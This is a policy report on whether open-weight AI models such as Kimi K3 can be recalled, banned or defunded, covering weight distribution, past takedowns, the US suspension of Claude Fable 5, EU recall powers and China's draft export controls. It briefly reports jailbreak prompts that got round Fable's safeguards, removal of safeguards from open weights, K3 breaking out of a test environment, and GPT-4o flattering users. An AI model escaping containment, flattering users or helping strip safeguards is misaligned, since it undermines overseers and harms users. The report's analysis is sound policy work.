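# Can open-weight AI models be stopped? Bans, funding cut-offs and other levers on released weights

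## What are open weights, and what does it take to produce and use them?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A language model turns text into numbers, performs a long series of multiplications and additions on them, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and they encode nearly everything the model can do. Anyone with the weights, free software and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission and usually without the developer's knowledge. They can also alter the model by training it further on their own examples or compressing it to fit a smaller machine. The altered version is called a derivative, and its maker can publish that too.

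The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters (here, the same as weights), it was then the largest open-weight model in the world, as Leung reported in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. It uses a "mixture of experts" design. According to the technical summary in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the network contains 896 small sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only 16 of them plus two that every token shares. The model therefore uses only about 104 billion parameters for each token, which lowers the cost of an answer.

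It doesn't shrink the file, though. Moonshot stores the weights at roughly four bits (half a byte) each, so 2.8 trillion of them take up about 1.4 terabytes, a figure that Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* also gives. An ordinary hard drive can hold that, and a one-gigabit connection can download it in a little over three hours. Running K3 is much harder than copying it, because the weights have to sit in fast memory spread over many AI chips. Moonshot AI's page in Dell's model catalogue lists only one compatible Dell machine, a data-centre server with Nvidia B300 chips.

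With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send requests and receive answers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their strongest models this way. The seller can refuse requests, raise the price or cut customers off. On 12 June 2026, a US export order required Anthropic to stop serving Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not tell users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, as the Japanese technology site @IT reports in *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026). Nobody can remotely shut off a copy of K3 on a company's own machines. Moonshot also runs its own API alongside the free download, and it can still cut off customers who use that.

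"Open-weight" is also a weaker term than "open-source", though people often use them interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that weights alone do not let people study and modify a system properly, because the training code and the facts about the training data stay hidden. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the Initiative's definition asks for. With K3, Moonshot released a technical report and parts of its software, as The Decoder reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, but it kept back the full training data and wrote its own licence. Ai2 (2026), a Seattle nonprofit, is one of the few developers that also publish the training data. The missing data seldom matters to someone who only wants to run a model, but it does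 matter to someone who wants to build the next version from scratch, so the public still depends on the developers for new models.

### From investor to user

Developing a model takes money before there are any weights to release. Qwen's parent company is Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud group. Moonshot, a start-up, has been in talks with Goldman Sachs about listing its shares in Hong Kong, according to Leung. In August 2026, Nvidia announced a $6 billion deal with the coding start-up Poolside to support open AI in the US, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*. France's Mistral raised €1.7 billion in late 2025, according to Clubic's *La nouvelle route de la soie ?*. Some governments are also involved. South Korea has named five national champions to build competitive domestic models, according to Hugging Face's *State of Open Source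 on Hugging Face: Spring 2026* (2026).

Much of this money goes on chips, which developers buy or rent. Nvidia is the main supplier, and Hugging Face's spring survey found that most open models run best on its chips. US export rules keep some Nvidia chips from Chinese buyers, and White House officials have accused Moonshot of using restricted ones for K3. A Chinese alternative already exists for running finished models. Moonshot released the weights of a successor to K3, of the same size, in early November, and Huawei announced that its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems could run it, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

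During training, the developer's engineers use chips and data to produce weights, and the developer spends money without earning any. The leading developers of open models in late 2026 are mostly Chinese: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai (which makes the GLM models), with Tencent, Xiaomi and MiniMax close behind. Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI also publish weights, generally for models much less capable than the best closed ones.

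Then the developer decides whether to publish. Publishing involves no payment, and uploading costs almost nothing, but once the weights are public, nobody controls all the copies. Moonshot sold access to K3 for eleven days before it released the weights, and K3.1 Pro also reached paying customers first. A government could therefore, in principle, forbid publication while leaving the paid service alone. Most Chinese labs do publish. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to wider adoption.

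The file next goes to a host, a site that stores weights for download. The largest is Hugging Face, a US company, and Moonshot also points users to ModelScope, its Chinese counterpart. Most downloads from Hugging Face are free and require no account, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*. The host pays for storage, which is a significant expense given that Ai2 alone now has an allowance of nearly two petabytes, and earns money from companies' subscriptions. Nvidia plans to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion and expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027, but Mint cites a Reuters report that the US Justice Department is investigating the deal on competition grounds.

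Many users never download a model's original file, instead using a version that hobbyists or small groups have compressed, adapted and posted. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) analyses Hugging Face's complete download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, while companies' share fell from around 70% to 37%.

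Inference providers earn money by running models on their own servers and selling access to them. Moonshot, for example, charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, about half the price of some US rivals. Leung reports that within 48 hours demand had strained its computing capacity so much that it stopped taking new subscribers. Other providers, such as the US firm Fireworks, serve open models that they did not make. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, open-weight models handled about a third of the traffic in late 2025 and more than half by mid-2026, according to Mozilla figures cited by @IT.

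Users who go through a provider pay by the token. Those who run the weights themselves pay for hardware and electricity, but usually not for the model. @IT, citing Mozilla, gives the example of the payments company Stripe, which cut its running costs by 73% by serving open models itself. Few organisations can run a model the size of K3, so most people who use it will do so through a paid service.

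### How widely people use them

By the end of November 2026 Hugging Face held more than 3 million public models, according to its autumn survey, which 凤凰网 summarised in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). That count overstates the variety, because in the spring about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads each, and the 200 most popular accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Most downloads are also of tiny models. The median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters, and K3 is nearly 7,000 times larger.

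Two estimates of model downloads put China ahead but differ widely on its share. In Hugging Face's spring survey, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year. A study by MIT and Hugging Face, which Clubic reports, puts China's share at 17.1% and the United States' at 15.86%. The two estimates probably cover different periods and differ in how they treat models with no clear home country, which make up about half of all-time downloads.

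Alibaba's own count is far larger, at 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026, as Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. But the 3 billion comes from Alibaba and the other two figures from Hugging Face, and automated systems that repeatedly download the same file inflate all such counts. Derivatives are a better sign that people are building on a model. Qwen had about 113,000 on Hugging Face in March and 151,448 by the summer, the latter a Hugging Face figure quoted by Constellation Research. The autumn survey counted more than 170,000.

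Researchers rely on open weights too. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) covers scientific papers that used a single family of language models. In 2026, 44% of these papers used an open-weight family, and 22% used Qwen, which is Chinese. Google's open Gemma models appeared in 1.9% and OpenAI's open models in 0.7%. A rule against Chinese weights would therefore affect a good deal of ordinary research.

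### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models is usually expressed as the number of months since a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. In points, that is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's estimate in October 2025 was three months. Hugging Face's autumn survey, which uses a different index, puts the lag at two to five months.

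K3 looked even closer on benchmarks. In Moonshot's own tests, it solved 67.5% of the software tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark, compared with 70% for Claude Fable 5 and 73% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it beat both at web search. It ranked fourth in the world on an outside index at release, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

Open models lag further behind closed ones on less familiar tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to have seen, and finds open models 8 to 10 months behind on the private set, nearly double the public gap. *K2-Horizon* (2026) includes a test in which models look for known errors in research papers. The closed GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of them, Z.ai's open GLM-5.3 found 51.5% and K3 found 48.8%. Six open models combined found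 fewer errors than GPT-6 Astra alone.

Governments care most about hacking skill, where open models lag behind closed ones by longer than average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts this lag at six to seven months as of October 2026. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months for the earlier GLM-5.2, down from six to ten for previous open models. Four months is a fair average for well-known tasks, but six to ten seems more likely for harder or unfamiliar ones. On any of these estimates, a freely downloadable model will probably be able to do within a year what only a closed model can do today.

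### Why people want them restricted, or protected

People who want limits worry mainly that someone with the weights can remove the safeguards in private, whereas a closed provider can watch for abuse and block it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sees clear benefits in open models but accepts that technical protections will withstand only some degree of tampering. In one concrete case, Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could work back from security fixes in the Firefox browser to working attacks, at about $1,000 each. Those fixes are public for a while before users receive the update. Papadatos, a critic whom The Next Web quotes in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, says the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities at all, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital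 cannot. In Washington, rivalry with China is a further motive for limits.

Supporters of open weights answer that people defending networks need them too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a security test in the summer of 2026. A letter of 24 July urged the US government not to restrict downloadable models broadly, citing innovation, security research and the ability to run AI on private infrastructure. Digital Trends reported that its backers doubled from 25 companies to 50 within a day and came to include OpenAI and Google, though not Amazon or Anthropic. Governments outside the US and China often value open weights for the independence they offer, because a model on domestic hardware keeps working whatever a foreign supplier or its government decides. The Fable 5 cut-off illustrated the risk of relying on a foreign supplier.

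### What "stopping" a model could mean

People who call for stopping open-weight models may have any of three aims. The first is to erase the released copies, which for K3 would mean deleting every copy and every derivative in every country. The second is to end lawful or commercial use. A government could forbid companies to download or run K3, or hosts and inference providers could drop it. Copies would survive, but a bank or a hospital would no longer use them. The third is to prevent future releases, so that a developer either doesn't train the next model or offers it only through an API. That would not affect K3 or K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November.

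Defunding can serve some of these aims. It means withdrawing the money, paid services or computing power needed to make and serve models. It has the most effect on activities that depend on payment, namely investment, chips, training and commercial inference, and little effect where nobody pays, such as when a user downloads a free file or runs a copy already on disk. If every investor and customer left Moonshot, the company might never train another Kimi model and its API would probably shut down, but K3 would keep running on any server that already holds the weights.

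## Can a model be recalled once its weights are public?

Moonshot can't recall K3 the way a carmaker recalls a car. A carmaker can usually trace each car's owner, but Moonshot has no list of who holds K3's weights, because most people who download from Hugging Face don't need an account and anyone with a copy can make another that is identical to the original. If Moonshot deleted its own upload, new users would have to look elsewhere, but people who already have the weights would keep them.

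In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which makes this comparison, reports more than 3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month. According to the paper, ending service can make a model much harder to get, but there is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing existing copies.

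### Keeping a copy is cheap, but serving it is not

Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out AI chips, gives K3's measured file size as 1.56 terabytes. That fits on a two-terabyte drive and takes about three and a half hours to download on a one-gigabit line. At 4 bits per weight, the file would be only 1.4 terabytes. It is larger mainly because the four-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights and because, as SemiAnalysis notes, Moonshot left some parts of the network, including the attention layers, uncompressed.

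Running the model takes far more equipment. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has about 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 1.4 terabytes of weights alone need 18 chips, or 20 at the measured size. Hyperstack used 32 because its software had to split the model into equal parts. K3's dimensions allow only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 parts, and a sixteenth of the model is too big for one chip. The system also needs the spare memory to store its working data for each conversation.

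Newer chips have more memory, so a model needs fewer of them. K3 barely fits on one machine with eight Nvidia B300s, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models. That is enough to run the model, but Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more for serving many customers.

Hyperstack's 32 chips cost $64 an hour, a discount rate for spare capacity that the company can take back. Runpod's *Deploying Kimi K3 in 4-bit on a single 8xB300 pod* quotes about $72 an hour for eight B300s, even when they are idle. Either would cost more than half a million dollars a year. A government could therefore look for companies serving K3 among the customers and owners of expensive data-centre equipment, of whom there are not very many, but to find every copy it would have to search for hard drives.

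Hardware costs are much less of an obstacle to someone who needs the model only briefly. Five hours on Hyperstack's cluster would cost $320, and the user could then shut the machines down and keep the file. Chip rental companies could in principle refuse such customers, but they would have to know what the customers were running.

### Mirrors and derivatives

CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, points out that a model file spreads not only through hosts but also through mirrors (duplicate download sites) and torrents. In a torrent, users' computers send pieces of the file directly to each other, so a court has no central server to shut down, and the file remains available as long as a few people keep sharing it.

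K3's size probably limits this kind of sharing, since few volunteers will devote 1.56 terabytes of disk and the necessary bandwidth. But companies routinely make full copies. Hyperstack needed a complete set of weights on each of its four machines and downloaded all four sets in about 32 minutes.

Derivatives make a recall even harder because they are different files with different names. Within two days of K3's release, GrEarl posted *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, a version converted for another family of programs. Nvidia has published a version in its own four-bit format, which SGLang's deployment guide supports. A third version, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, compresses the weights to about two and a half bits each. If all the weights were compressed that far, the model would take up less than 0.9 terabytes and fit in the memory of eleven H100s, probably with some loss of quality. A host that searched only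 for exact duplicates of Moonshot's files would miss all three versions.

These have "Kimi" in their names, but many derivatives don't name the original model. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, mention a model from Rio de Janeiro's city government, Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think, all built on Alibaba's Qwen. A thorough recall of Qwen would have to include them, and Alibaba has no authority over the three governments.

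Users can also remove the safeguards that a developer trains into released weights. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel count thousands of versions on Hugging Face with the safeguards removed.

### Two removals that left the model in circulation

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March someone posted a torrent of the weights, about 219 gigabytes, on the message board 4chan. Meta then sent copyright notices to websites. One notice led the code-sharing site GitHub to take down a program that downloaded the leaked files.

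The torrent kept working. Within about a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, free software that ran the smaller versions on an ordinary laptop. At the end of March, university researchers announced Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA. To respect Meta's licence, they initially published only the differences between their weights and Meta's. These were useless without a copy of the original weights, but by then plenty of people had one. Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for free download and commercial use that July.

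Meta had a legal claim against the people who posted LLaMA. Runway, which makes video and image software, had no such claim over its image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, because it had published the model on Hugging Face in October 2022 under a licence that gave users permanent rights to copy and pass on the weights. At the end of August 2024, Runway deleted its models from Hugging Face, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, without giving a public reason. Eight months earlier, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory had recommended that sites stop distributing versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures, because its training data included images of child sexual abuse.

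When Runway left Hugging Face and stopped distributing Stable Diffusion 1.5, programs that fetched the model from its address stopped working until developers pointed them elsewhere. This was easy to do because another account on the site put up a copy of the same weights. The model's many derivatives also stayed online.

Meta tried to contain its model in the first weeks after a leak, while Runway deleted a model that had been public for nearly two years. Neither company got the weights back. These are only two cases, and a faster, better-funded effort might do more, particularly against a file as large as K3's, but it would have to begin before other companies had copied the weights.

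### Switching off a hosted model

In June 2026 the US government had two closed models withdrawn within hours. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got round Fable's safeguards. With these prompts, Fable would identify weaknesses in software, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one.

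According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government letter received on 12 June barred foreign nationals, including those working at Anthropic, from using two of the company's models. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the ban as the first use of US export controls on an AI model rather than on chips.

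Anthropic complied but objected to "recalling a commercial model" used by hundreds of millions of people over what it considered a narrow flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the fix, a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers) that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government restored access to Mythos for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned for everyone the next day. Every user got the repaired version because no other version was available. A developer of open weights can also publish a repaired model, but people who prefer the old one can keep it.

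This worked because Anthropic had kept the weights to itself. If someone had stolen them before 12 June, the order would not have affected the stolen copy, and Anthropic would have been in much the same position as Meta in 2023.

The shutdown also didn't remove the capability that had worried the government. In Anthropic's tests, every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the weakness. One was Kimi K2.7, from a series that Moonshot releases as open weights. Anthropic had an interest in finding this, since it was arguing that the order had been unnecessary. But if the result is right, people could have kept doing the same thing with a downloaded model throughout the eighteen-day ban. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised that nobody could take them away. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the release as a response to Washington.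 The advertising may well have been a response, but Z.ai must have trained the model long before the order.

### What the EU could order

The European Union's AI Act includes a recall power that covers open-weight models. It applies to "general-purpose" models such as K3 and the Claude models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict the availability of such a model, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus left the article unchanged. Under Article 101, a provider that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

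The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. In September, when asked about security incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Its first formal steps were much milder. In late August, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent providers requests for information (on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Some requests concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

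If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself. It may then hold talks with the provider, and the Commission can make the provider's promises binding. Article 93 expressly requires an evaluation that raises serious concern before the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk. The article sets no such condition for a recall, so in principle the Commission could act faster in an emergency.

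It is less clear what a recall would involve for open weights. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the recall of an AI *system* as any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. A system is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot, and the Act has no separate definition for recalling a model. If the Commission applied the same definition to models, a developer would have to try to end the model's use, but would not necessarily break the law if copies survived. That seems the only workable reading for open weights, since Moonshot can't disable or retrieve a copy of K3 on a server in Frankfurt.

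The European Commission could probably still ask Moonshot to shut off its API in the EU, delete its official uploads or block European visitors from them, stop offering support and updates there, and tell known business customers to stop using the model. The Act covers providers outside the EU and models that they give away free, according to the Commission's guidance. Collecting a fine from a company with no staff or assets in Europe is harder, so the threat of a fine would matter most to developers that want to sell there.

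Derivatives are a further problem. An Article 93 request goes to a provider, and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines normally treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Very few derivatives come close. A hobbyist who compresses K3 therefore usually doesn't count as its provider. Moonshot does, but it doesn't control the hobbyist's file.

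CEPS concludes that the Act applies beyond Europe's borders but that its enforcement mechanisms cannot keep up with the spread of a downloadable model. That is a fair criticism if the aim is to erase the model. But Article 93 gives the Commission serious power to stop a developer from promoting and selling a model in Europe, and most large European companies would probably be reluctant to keep using a model that its developer had officially recalled.

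### What fades with time, and what doesn't

Old weights lose most of their commercial value without any recall. Moonshot AI released K3 about a month after GLM-5.2 appeared, and a successor to K3 less than four months later. In tests Moonshot published, GLM-5.2 solved 46.2% of the DeepSWE software tasks, 21 points below K3. A company that rents chips by the hour has little reason to run last year's model when a better one is free to download, and hardly anyone now uses the original LLaMA for practical work. For a government mainly worried about Chinese models' market share, any particular set of weights will stop mattering fairly soon, although its replacement may well be Chinese too.

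Dangerous capabilities last longer, because someone who wants to do harm needs only a model that is good enough for the purpose, which may not be the latest one. If newer models have better safeguards, an old one may be more useful. Image generators are the clearest example. *Open Technical Problems* reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a report by the US government advisory agency NTIA, adds that the models involved have far fewer than 10 billion parameters. That makes them tiny next to K3 and cheap to run.

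A model's usefulness for hacking only partly fades with age. A particular attack stops working once people install the fix, so a list of known weaknesses goes out of date, but the skill of finding new ones remains useful. GLM-5.3 can work back from a security fix in Firefox to an attack, and there will be more fixes to work from next month. Old weights also become easier to run as chips improve and people find better ways to compress them, so K3 may eventually run on equipment that a small criminal group could afford.

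Stronger defences against misuse can reduce the danger from a model already in circulation. Hospitals can install security updates faster, for example, and companies that make DNA to order can check more carefully what they are making and for whom. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend stricter screening of DNA orders, which would work just as well against a copy of the model that nobody knows about.

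## Can a developer's own government stop it from publishing?

A government has its best chance of stopping a model before the developer publishes it. At that stage one company controls the weights, and its government can reach the company's offices, staff and bank accounts. A ban on releasing the weights therefore doesn't require the government to find copies, but the developer must keep the weights secure, because a leak like LLaMA's would put them into circulation anyway.

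In October 2026, China proposed export controls that could allow it to block developers from publishing. The draft would let developers keep publishing after some paperwork, but it would also give the government a chance to refuse.

### China's draft export controls

China's Ministry of Commerce keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), recent additions have mostly been in fields where China dominates world production, such as rare earths and battery materials, which gives Beijing leverage over other countries. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Beijing added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app's US assets went to an American buyer.

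Chinese officials began closed-door talks about AI models in June 2026. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026). On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's technology export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a commentary by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

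The bans cover AI that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if the AI reaches set performance levels and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover powerful AI agents for use in such systems, and large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese law. The licence requirements are broader. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists AI that finds software vulnerabilities, agents that plan tasks and use tools, some chip designs, and technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips into a cluster.

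The entry that matters most for open weights covers the "core technologies" of large models, including the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for making training and inference more efficient. A developer would need a licence to export them if the model took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures at the time of export.

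ChinaTalk and Jincheng Tongda & Neal both say that meeting one of these conditions is enough. The Straits Times reported that the developer must also have trained the model on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. But the two law firms treat important data as a separate entry with its own exceptions, for instance where such data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets several safety conditions.

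No Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations by 20 October, according to Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk cites. The largest were at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. K3 uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, so the number of training tokens it would need to reach the threshold is

10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^14,

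or about 160 trillion. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025.

The size threshold already covers some models. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models since mid-2024 with more than two trillion parameters: K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Total size is a better guide to what Chinese labs can do than training operations, because they favour mixture-of-experts designs, which take relatively little computing to train for their size. But a developer could stay under the threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

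The top-ten condition is much vaguer. The ranking can be based on overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or something else, and the ministries haven't named a body to do the ranking. Existing leaderboards often rank models differently. A fairly weak model could qualify just because many people use it.

### What developers could still do

IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the ministry's question-and-answer statement, which sets out the exemptions. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open-sourcing or an academic paper. Developers that open-source other AI technology would get an automatic licence and could export the technology almost as soon as they reported it.

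For a model that meets one of the three conditions, the results depend heavily on how the developer supplies it:

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | Outside the controls |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Needs a licence, which can be automatic |
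| Gives unpublished weights to a foreign customer | Needs a licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Needs a licence, which can be automatic |
| Passes on weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The automatic licence applies only to technology on the licensing list, so a developer could not use it to publish a malware generator that falls under one of the bans.

Nobody outside the ministry knows how automatic these licences will be. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, cites Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who finds it unclear what the fast-track process will mean in practice. Colville also thinks the new requirements could delay or prevent deals between Chinese developers and global cloud companies. Even if officials approve every application at first, they could start refusing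 some later without a new law. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, similarly reads the draft as Beijing making clear that it can cut off the supply, though it isn't doing so now.

Moving the company abroad probably wouldn't get round the controls. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led to the deal being reversed. Under Announcement 48, a change from Chinese to foreign ownership or control of a technology counts as an export that companies must report. ChinaTalk expects such deals to need an export licence in future, wherever the company is registered.

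### Would the draft have stopped Kimi K3 or GLM-5.4?

K3 is well short of 10^26 operations on any plausible estimate, but its 2.8 trillion parameters easily exceed the size threshold. It also ranked fourth in the world on an outside index at release. But Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, so they are now in the public domain and the draft wouldn't restrict them. Moonshot would need a licence only to export unpublished material, such as training code.

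If the draft had been in force in July, Moonshot would have had to apply for a licence before publishing K3, and by the ministry's account would have received one automatically. Applying would probably have delayed the release only briefly, if at all. The draft would have stopped the release only if officials had decided that K3's hacking abilities fell under one of the bans.

GLM-5.4 shows how a model can stay under the numerical thresholds. Z.ai released it on 23 November with 750 billion parameters, less than half the parameter threshold. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. Reaching 10^26 operations would have taken five times as much computing as any earlier Chinese model, which is unlikely because GLM-5.4 builds on an existing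 model.

The remaining condition is a top-ten ranking. If Z.ai's comparison is right, GLM-5.4 could well make the top ten on at least one measure, such as training efficiency, but a company's lawyers would have to guess which leaderboard the ministry will use. They can check a parameter count in a minute, so Z.ai's planned GLM-5.5, with roughly three trillion parameters, would be a much simpler case, though it is behind schedule.

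### What has happened since the draft

One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of any of the 40 technologies before making them, and to register any already under way. The requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk found no precedent for it in earlier revisions and thinks the government is collecting data to help it decide what to license. The form has fields for the recipient and the end use, which a developer can't fill in for a file that anyone may download. It also has a field for exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open releases.

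In practice, registration hasn't prevented publication. By 22 October, less than a week after the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to a social media account run by China's state broadcaster and quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, which is as large as K3, in early November.

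The consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a defence of the draft in a state newspaper, still described the controls as a future measure. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, also treated them as a proposal. So developers have to register but don't yet need the new licences.

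### Developers acted before the rule was final

Several Chinese developers changed what they released anyway. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg on 17 November that Alibaba had launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and Moonshot had done something similar with K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson link these changes to the proposed export ban.

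That explanation fits Tencent and Moonshot fairly well. Under the draft, a model that is good at writing malicious code might fall under a ban, while one that isn't could get an automatic licence. So a developer that wants to keep publishing has a reason to weaken this one ability, but little commercial reason to do so, since some customers would pay for a model that has it.

Both models came out within about a month of the draft, though, and removing material from the early stages of training would normally have to start before the draft came out. The companies may have made the changes late in training, which is quicker, or they may have known about the draft in advance. The ministry says it consulted major companies beforehand.

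They also had safety reasons. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. K3 had broken out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models would soon be able to do real harm through hacking and later through biology. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft, after carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

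Alibaba's decision is harder to attribute to the draft. An automatic licence would have let it publish the weights, and in 2025 it had already withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, the strongest models in the series. It also has a commercial motive, because customers who can't download a model have to pay Alibaba or one of its partners to use it. In September it announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, which will be expensive to train. The draft may have given Alibaba another reason by requiring a licence for weights while leaving API sales uncontrolled, but Alibaba might well have made the same choice without it.

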